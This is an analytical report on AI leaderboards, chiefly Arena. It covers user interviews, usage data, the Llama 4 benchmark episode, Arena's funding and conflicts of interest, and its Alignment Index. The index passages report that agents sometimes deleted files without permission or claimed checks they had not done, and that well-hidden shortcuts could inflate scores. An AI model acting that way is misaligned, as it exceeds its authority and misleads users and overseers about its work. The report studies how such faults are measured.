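In October Arena introduced an Alignment Index that directly measures this fault, which Arena calls "deceptive completion", along with unauthorized actions and false attribution. In the first edition, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not. On 18 November Arena revised the signals in its agent ranking and added an overall index, so scores from the June version may not be comparable with later ones.

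## Interviews and usage data on whether people follow the rankings

A leaderboard has authority only if people act on its rankings, however reliable those rankings are. Researchers have looked for evidence that people do so by asking them how they choose AI models and by comparing models' scores with how much people use them. Usage records show which models people chose but not why, while interviews can reveal their reasons, though people don't always know what influenced them.

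### How researchers pick a model

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in an interdisciplinary area. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and participants' referrals. Some already knew the interviewer, a master's student in language processing who regularly used leaderboards. The same student coded all the transcripts, attaching 71 different labels to 210 passages and grouping the labels into themes, and sent each participant a summary to correct.

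Seven of the eight interviewees relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one estimated that 90% of their usage came from recommendations. They trusted colleagues more than independent evaluators, and independent evaluators more than the companies selling the models. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it. Once they found one that worked well enough, they tended to keep using it in later projects.

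Sadeghi and colleagues coded six of their eight participants as showing "pragmatic skepticism" and only three as using rankings to narrow their options. These counts support a weaker claim than the study's central finding, that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. The lower numbers are easier to believe because five of the eight had barely known that leaderboards existed, and someone who has never looked at a ranking can't have relied on it directly.

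All eight interviewees preferred crowd-voted leaderboards to fixed tests, partly because real users had written the prompts. But the interviewer had shown them a comparison of the two designs, so for some this was probably a first impression rather than a preference they had acted on.

Only the three language-processing researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the top models. Their reviewers expected it. In human–computer interaction, reviewers accepted papers that used older models, and in systems and privacy they cared more about formal guarantees. Even in language processing, the pressure may not come from leaderboards, since comparing a new method with the best existing one is ordinary scientific practice. One participant took comparison models from earlier papers.

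The study's eight participants came from one university's network, with only two or three in a subfield, so they can't represent their disciplines or show how common any of this is. The study is more useful for showing how a ranking might matter to people who hardly look at it.

### What scores are worth at work

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All three groups used scores to compare models, but only the researchers treated a better score as enough to call a model good. One researcher said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A software developer said they had never seen anybody launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

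A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. If buyers use leaderboards in the same way, a developer has a strong reason to avoid a bad rank but less reason to compete for first place rather than fifth. The formal models of competition for the top rank would then overstate its value, at least with these buyers.

Hardy and colleagues compared the answers with a standard theory of why people adopt a technology. In that theory, adoption depends on whether the technology is useful, easy to use and well supported, and on whether people who matter expect others to use it. For the product and policy staff, benchmarks met every condition except usefulness. Benchmarks therefore seem to have authority even among people who don't find them useful, although the researchers mostly inferred the social expectation from how often scores appear in papers and marketing.

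People may also defer to scores they don't understand. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they select language models. Even those with technical training found leaderboards hard to navigate and struggled to say what a score would mean for their projects. Yet they thought seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top scorer, even over a model that would work equally well in practice and fit the city's other values better.

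This was only a prediction about their own behaviour, but the city took it seriously. Its public overview of more than 30 models replaces raw quality scores with ratings from one to five and shows them alongside energy use, cost and bias, and no model came out best on every measure.

People at the city also wanted different things from a model. Six of the seven experts who answered a questionnaire gave inclusion the highest possible mark, but the 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered similar questions cared far more about quality and factual accuracy. A single ranking would have had to favour one group's priorities.

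### What corporate buyers report

The clearest evidence that companies consult Arena comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers and spoke to more than two dozen buyers. They report that companies increasingly use outside rankings such as Arena's as a first filter. They compare these rankings to the research company Gartner's "Magic Quadrant", a chart that many businesses consult before buying software. The companies then run their own trials and ask their employees, and one buyer said that "you still need to assess yourself."

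The firm had invested in Arena's company shortly before, so it had an interest in Arena seeming important. Still, the account is believable because it describes a limited role for Arena, which is helping a model get onto the shortlist. Buyers don't test models that aren't on the shortlist, so those models lose the sale.

Rankings are less prominent in the firm's next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which asked 100 executives at large companies about the models and applications they used. The reported reasons for their choices include strength at particular tasks, early adoption and the cost of switching, but not public rankings. For applications, 65% preferred established suppliers when available, citing trust and easier integration and purchasing. The sample was not random, and the firm discloses that it owns a stake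 in OpenAI, the leader in the survey.

Other surveys of business buyers had mixed results. The buyers described in Fortune (2026) cared more about whether tools connect to their existing systems than about having smarter models. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think*, a survey by another investor, Menlo Ventures, found that companies put performance ahead of price and that developers tend to stay with the model they choose. A company that cares about performance may well look at a leaderboard, but it could also test models in a trial.

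### Comparing scores with use

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* states that leaderboard rank "correlates with commercial adoption" and cites Chang and colleagues (2024). That work is a general survey of how researchers evaluate language models, so it is unlikely to contain the market data needed to support the claim.

Raw download counts, the obvious measure of use for open-weight models, are misleading. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a small model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a very large one, because it is cheaper to run and developers often load it in automated tests. The report therefore compares each model with others of similar size. Old software that keeps loading the same models also inflates the counts, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A small, low-ranked model could easily have more downloads than the leader without more people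 choosing it.

Paid traffic is a better measure of whether people follow the rankings. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, matched usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with scores from Arena and from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Customers often used a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving that traffic to the better-scoring open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

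These customers were not choosing by score and price alone. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information may explain the difference. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Its customers are probably more willing than most to try open models, so the preference for closed models may be stronger elsewhere.

Nagle and Yue put open models at about 97% of closed models' performance on Arena, but a percentage makes little sense on a scale where only differences between scores matter. If the best score is around 1,500, a shortfall of 2.75% is about 41 points, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place in Arena's November table. The problem with percentages doesn't affect the cases where an open model scored higher.

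*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers are probably more established companies. On both platforms, at least 90% of the traffic went to models that scored well below the best available on an index from Artificial Analysis. Programmers used models close to the top, while people translating text or role-playing used much weaker ones. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mainly took traffic from older Sonnets, which suggests that many customers choose a developer first and then upgrade.

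In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies had three or more model families in testing or production. But in Azure's records, Demirer and colleagues found that most companies using several models in a month sent more than 90% of their traffic to one. A ranking could therefore strongly influence which models companies try but have little influence on which they keep.

A more recent analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026), found no detectable relationship between Artificial Analysis index scores and OpenRouter traffic, using October 2026 data for 26 models. The top scorer was fifth in traffic, and the most-used model scored below the median. The analysis is an automated regression, worth following up but not relying on.

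The result is much less precise than "no relationship" suggests. For two models 30 points apart on the index, the confidence interval for the higher scorer's expected traffic runs from about an eighth of the lower scorer's to about 3.3 times as much. The sample also includes only models that had reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. If rankings work as a first filter, as the corporate buyers described, much of their effect would be on which models reach the top 50.

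### Why a correlation can't settle the question

Even a large and precise study of this kind would not settle whether people follow the rankings. Good models tend to rank high and attract customers, so rank and use could rise together even if no customer saw the ranking. Caoui (2025) found that the quality Arena's voters perceive in a model is strongly associated with its performance on benchmarks. A company running its own trial would probably notice some of the same strengths.

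The same problem affects Raman and colleagues' finding that models near the top of Arena handled most of OpenRouter's traffic. Customers may follow Arena's rankings, or they may like the same models as Arena's voters for the same reasons.

A correlation of zero between rank and usage doesn't show that rankings have no effect. Suppose a high rank doubles a model's traffic, but highly ranked models also cost more, and the higher price cuts their traffic in half. The two effects cancel out, so rank appears to make no difference. Adjusting for price helps only if the analysis also accounts for everything else that matters, such as speed, habit and the kind of work customers do. Price may not be the main factor. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models costing 10% less had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage.

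Timing also makes the preference for closed models hard to interpret. Open models usually matched the best closed ones within three to six months, according to Nagle and Yue. A closed model could win customers because it ranked first at launch, then keep them out of habit after an open model overtook it. Current rank would then be a poor guide to current use, even though the earlier rank had influenced customers' choice.

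### Influence at second hand

The researchers who relied on their peers may still have been following leaderboards indirectly. Suppose 90% of people copy a colleague, 7% run their own tests and 3% take the top model on a leaderboard. If the colleagues chose in the same way, the share of all choices that go back to the leaderboard, x, satisfies

x = 0.03 + 0.9x

which gives 30%. Only 3 people in 100 looked at the ranking, but it decided the choice of 30.

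This is only an illustration. Real colleagues also report what went wrong when they used a model, and the person they advise may test the model again. Some recommendations have nothing to do with rankings. One systems researcher in the Waterloo interviews chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Nobody has yet traced a group's recommendations back to their origins, so the size of this indirect effect is unknown. But a person saying they rely on friends and not leaderboards is weak evidence that leaderboards didn't influence them.

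A ranking can also keep its authority among people who don't believe in it if they all expect others to pay attention to it, as happened with the law school deans. A customer who thinks a ranking is meaningless may still reasonably choose a highly ranked model because it is easier to defend to a manager, and a developer with the same doubts may reasonably advertise the model's rank to that customer.

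Sadeghi and colleagues make the related argument that leaderboards are valuable less for their accuracy than as shared reference points that narrow down an overwhelming number of options. Their interviews only partly fit this explanation, since most participants had barely known about the leaderboards. The explanation fits best when people have to justify a choice to others, as the language-processing researchers did to reviewers.

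If a ranking has authority because people expect others to follow it, private doubts won't do much to weaken it. Seven of the eight Waterloo researchers already knew that developers could game fixed tests, and five said that votes on arenas might be manipulated. A public scandal could do more damage than the same facts known privately, because each person would have reason to think that everyone else had stopped consulting the ranking.

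## Case histories of publicity, money and damaged credibility

Arena had its own public scandal in April 2025, when Meta advertised a score from a version of its model that the public could not download. Singh and colleagues published their critical audit later that month. If a leaderboard's authority depends on its validity, revelations like these should reduce its submissions, votes, press coverage or revenue, at least until it fixes the fault.

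### Llama 4 in April 2025

Meta released the models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on the first weekend of April. Maverick quickly took second place on Arena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In its launch statement, which Willison reproduced, Meta credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

That wording was accurate, and the name of the entry on Arena also ended in "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta didn't mention that the score was for a different version from the one people could download. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

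Within days, Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and said it was changing its policies, according to the statement that Willison quotes. The battles showed that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). These features are much like the ones Arena's style correction tries to discount. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, based on a reading of the battles, expresses bafflement that voters kept choosing answers that were often wrong and far too wordy. This was one person's impression, not a count, but it fits the earlier evidence that voters miss factual errors.

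By 12 April the public version had its own rank, 32nd according to The Decoder. Both versions came from the same company and model family, so the drop from second place gives some idea of how far a developer could climb by customizing a model for Arena's voters. How much of the difference came from style is unknown, because Meta may have changed other things too.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that, on the group's index of fixed tests, Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at the time of its release. This rank isn't directly comparable with Arena's, because Arena's table contained more models and often several versions of each. But neither rank suggests that the public version was the second-best model in the world.

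Reporters mostly blamed Meta. Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* described the company as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark", and Gizmodo expected more companies to do the same. heise online also criticized Arena, saying the site was not a particularly meaningful benchmark because its voters can judge by completely different standards.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests that the problem went beyond Arena. According to The Decoder, he also said in the interview that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's whole generative AI group. LeCun is not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found a start-up and was critical of Meta's management. The benchmarks also may not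 have been the only cause of the upheaval, because many people considered Llama 4 a flop anyway, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

In one respect, authority did follow validity here, since the misleading rank lasted only about a week as a measure of the public model and Meta's reputation suffered. But the correction depended on Arena, which had the battle data and could test the public version. This may have made the site look more trustworthy than before, even though its loose rules had allowed the problem.

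### What investors and developers paid for

The *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg had already covered the site by the time of the audit. Arena had just become a company, and it announced its first large investment about a month after the Llama 4 affair.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
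| June 2026 | None announced | None announced | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Not announced |

*LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026) reported the first valuation, and Arena itself announced the latest one. Annualized revenue is what a company earns over a short period, scaled up to a year. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Arena's customers pay for what they use and don't subscribe, so the $100 million is a rate that could fall quickly.

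The money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that Arena launched in September 2025. A developer or other business pays to have Arena's visitors assess a model, and receives a detailed analysis of the model's strengths and weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that customers can verify the figures against samples of the feedback. The price depends on the number of battles, according to Sacra's investment research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

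Arena's revenue growth doesn't prove that the revelations did no damage. The paid service began months after both of them, so there were no earlier sales to lose. The people with the most reason to leave were also those who read the leaderboard for free, because selective disclosure, the audit's main complaint, misleads them. Developers benefit from it, so they had little reason to take their money elsewhere.

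Some customers may not care much about the public ranking. A developer could think it was worthless and still pay to learn which of two drafts people prefer. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which pay people to judge or improve the output of AI models. When Arena raised its first funding round, Bucky Moore of the investment firm Lightspeed called it "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" in a statement published by LMArena.

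That whole market was growing fast. The Next Web reports that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion by April. Arena grew faster, more than tripling between December and June, but from a much smaller base.

Investors paid more for each dollar of Arena's revenue than for its competitors'. Sacra puts Arena's January valuation at about 57 times annualized revenue, against roughly 20 times for Mercor and Scale AI at their latest rounds. By October, Arena's multiple was at most about 31, if revenue had not fallen since June. The premium may reflect the value of a famous ranking, which attracts for free the votes that competitors have to pay for, or it may just reflect hopes for faster growth.

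Submissions and votes are better evidence than revenue, because they existed before April 2025. In *LMArena*, a profile for investors, Zhang reports that Arena had evaluated over 400 models by that month. LMArena (2026) reports more than 400 new evaluations between May 2025 and January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, Arena evaluated about as many models in eight months as in its first two years. Developers clearly kept submitting models, though they were also releasing more of them, and Arena had more kinds of ranking to enter.

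The vote counts are harder to interpret. LMArena reports 50 million votes over those eight months, while Zhang gives just over 3 million in total by April 2025 and over 3.5 million by September. LMArena's figure includes votes on images and video, and the two sources are probably not counting the same thing. Neither set of figures suggests that voters left after the scandal. Zhang's imply about 100,000 votes a month afterward, close to the average before it, and LMArena's imply an enormous increase.

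Better rules, such as the "preliminary" label and the list of retired models, could explain why people stayed. New products are an even simpler explanation for the rise in votes. A visitor who came in late summer 2025 to try Google's "nano-banana" image model may never have heard of Llama 4. Separating these explanations would require monthly figures for the text leaderboard alone, starting before April 2025.

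### When the ranked companies pay

Arena's position resembles that of credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. This raises the concern that a customer could buy a better rank. Singh and colleagues did not accuse Arena of changing votes for anyone in their audit, but their data predates the paid service, so it can't settle whether customers buy rank.

Arena decides how often to show each model, how many private variants to accept, and when to retire an old model. Under commercial pressure, it could make many small decisions of this kind in a customer's favour without falsifying anything and without anyone intending to cheat.

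In its May 2025 announcement, LMArena promised that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust or great science". A promise alone is weak assurance, but Sacra argues that the company also has a financial reason to keep it. Customers pay because people see Arena as impartial, so the service would lose value if laboratories thought they could buy a rank. The customers are also rivals, so Google, for example, would have reason to complain if it suspected that OpenAI was getting special treatment.

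This protects customers from each other better than it protects readers. The large laboratories all benefit from private tests with unpublished scores, so none has a reason to object. A small developer that doesn't pay, or a buyer who uses the table to choose a model, has much less influence. The argument also applies only to favours that somebody would notice.

Arena has made some of its work easier to check. It released its ranking code in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. Outsiders can now see how votes become scores and look for sudden changes in past rankings, but they can't check which models Arena chose to show or what it did in private tests. Arena also funds outside research on evaluation through an academic programme. This research could produce useful criticism, though researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that supports them.

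Angelopoulos has also defended the ranking itself. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he argues that tens of millions of real votes make it structurally hard to train a model for the test. The argument is persuasive about memorizing questions but less so about appealing to voters' taste, since the experimental version of Maverick did well on new questions from real visitors.

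Arena has shown that its votes can be used to climb its rankings. In October 2026 it announced a method for training image models with 5 million of its votes and explicit scoring criteria, which took FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. LMArena had objected to the training experiment by Singh and colleagues because it used an automated judge instead of live votes. The new result comes from a live ranking, although for images rather than chat. It doesn't show how much the votes contributed, or whether the model would please people elsewhere just as much. Still, it makes access to Arena's data, which Arena controls, look valuable.

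The company now also competes in its own rankings. Arena announced in October that Max, its product for sending each request to a suitable model, "achieves frontier performance in Agent Arena", the company's ranking of AI agents. The measurement may be fair, but this conflict of interest is more direct than the one with paying customers, and competition between laboratories does nothing to control it.

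Some of Arena's investors also have an interest in the results. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, has taken part in all three of Arena's funding rounds. Investors don't run the leaderboard, and Arena's other backers have different holdings. But a newspaper would normally tell its readers if one of its investors owned part of a company it was covering.

### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its third round, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which measures agents' unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims of finished work instead of people's preferences. Arena presented the index as part of a larger role. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes the company's argument that fixed benchmarks fail once a model notices it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral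 third party to check how AI behaves in real use.

The first edition had about 3,300 real sessions per model, if they were evenly spread. That is enough to measure common faults well but barely enough for rare ones. If one model deleted files without permission in 1% of its sessions and another did so in 1.5%, the difference would be close to what chance could produce.

Detecting the faults is the harder problem. A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the user had allowed it. To catch a false claim, the evaluator has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Any fault the evaluator misses counts as good behaviour, so a model that hides its shortcuts well could score higher than one that takes fewer and admits them. If language models do some of the evaluation, their preference for their own answers may bias the results.

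A convincing check would have experts review a random sample of sessions, including ones that passed, without knowing which model was used in each. The index's operators could then publish the share of faults it missed for each model. If that share were the same for every model, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be roughly right, whereas unequal shares could change the ranking.

The ranking made the news before any outsider could have done such a check. IT之家 reported the next day that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The report was mainly about the funding round, so the index got attention partly because a well-known company had launched it. This is the clearest sign in Arena's history of one measurement's authority carrying over to another that works completely differently.

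Press attention is only the beginning of authority, though. The index would have full authority if developers changed their training because of it, or if buyers rejected a model that scored poorly. It is reasonable to take the index seriously, since few other organizations can observe so many people using different companies' agents for their own work.

### Launches, headlines and bets

Other large developers also quote Arena results at launches, as Meta did. The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings in their announcements. More than a year after Llama 4, then, the largest developers still thought a high rank was worth advertising. Like the law school deans, they could do so without believing in the rankings themselves.

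The ranks are also regularly in the news. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), one of its weekly reports on Arena, announced in September that Alibaba's new video model had entered the top three. A note in the report cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability, and that readers should treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

But the same report also says that the Chinese model GLM-5.3-max had fallen five places in a week, to 20th. Two of those places were lost to new models that entered above it, and a tiny change in scores could explain the other three, because models in that part of the table were only about a point apart. The warnings were correct, but a weekly ranking depends on having changes to report each week.

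Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, attach money directly to leaderboard ranks. In 2025 Polymarket ran contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a given month, and settled them by the top score in Arena's text table. Bettors had to predict what the table would show, whether or not they thought it was right. The contract's wording gives the table this authority, so evidence about the table's validity can't weaken it unless the wording changes.

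Such contracts also give outsiders a reason to cheat, since about a hundred false votes can lift a new model past close rivals. A dishonest bettor would have to get past Arena's filters and work out which model was which. It would be easier, and within the site's rules, to look for promising models under code names and bet before their release. Nobody would go to much trouble to win a small sum, so the size of the bets matters.

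Attention can also concentrate on one leaderboard because its competitors fail. Yupp, another start-up that collected votes on AI models, had raised $33 million but closed in March 2026. The Next Web slightly overstated the effect when it concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left, since the French government's compar:IA was still collecting votes. In January, The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) had also described Scale AI's SEAL Showdown as a competitor whose rankings aimed to better represent languages, regions and professions.

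Yupp's failure fits the participation loop. Developers want feedback from the busiest site, and visitors want to try the newest models, so a smaller arena struggles to attract either. Sacra describes Arena's business in almost the same way, with more users producing more votes, which make the leaderboard more credible and attract more developers. But start-ups fail for many reasons, and running a free website that answers every question twice with expensive models costs a lot. Nobody compared the quality of Yupp's and Arena's rankings. Yupp's closure would suggest that accuracy wasn't enough to survive if its ranking was as accurate as Arena's, but if it was worse, users and developers may have chosen the better one.

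### Evaluators that retire their own tests

Arena has mostly answered criticism by adding new tables and corrections next to the old ones. Other evaluators have removed tests they no longer trusted. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025 because the tests were becoming outdated, even though the leaderboard had plenty of submissions.

A more recent case is the index published by Artificial Analysis, the testing company whose scores Nagle and Yue compared with usage, which combines several benchmarks into one number. On 27 October 2026 the company replaced a version it had launched only in January (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It dropped three benchmarks, including a test of scientific programming called SciCode, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions, with a refined version containing 1,000 questions. In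 its own test of factual knowledge, it removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong. For the first time, most of the index (60%) came from tests with private questions or answers.

This fits the rival explanation much better. The evaluator stopped relying on some of its measurements, however familiar, when it found they had become less useful. It could do this because it chooses and runs the tests itself. Arena can't replace its voters in the same way, and a developer who had just reached first place would object if it tried.

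The new version shows how much a ranking can depend on such choices. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have prepared more heavily for public tests, in which case the old index overstated their models' ability. Or closed models may simply be better at the long scientific and coding tasks that the new tests give more weight. Dave and colleagues found the same difficulty in their simulated market, where hiding a test and changing what it measured had separate effects. Artificial Analysis could check which explanation is right by writing private questions that match the old public ones in subject and difficulty, and seeing whether the open models still fall behind.

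Readers who had used the January version to choose an open model might reasonably wonder whether they had made a mistake. The index kept its name and the same company behind it, so the new tests took on its authority the day they appeared, much as the Alignment Index took on Arena's. Unlike Arena, Artificial Analysis gave up its old measurements for the new ones.
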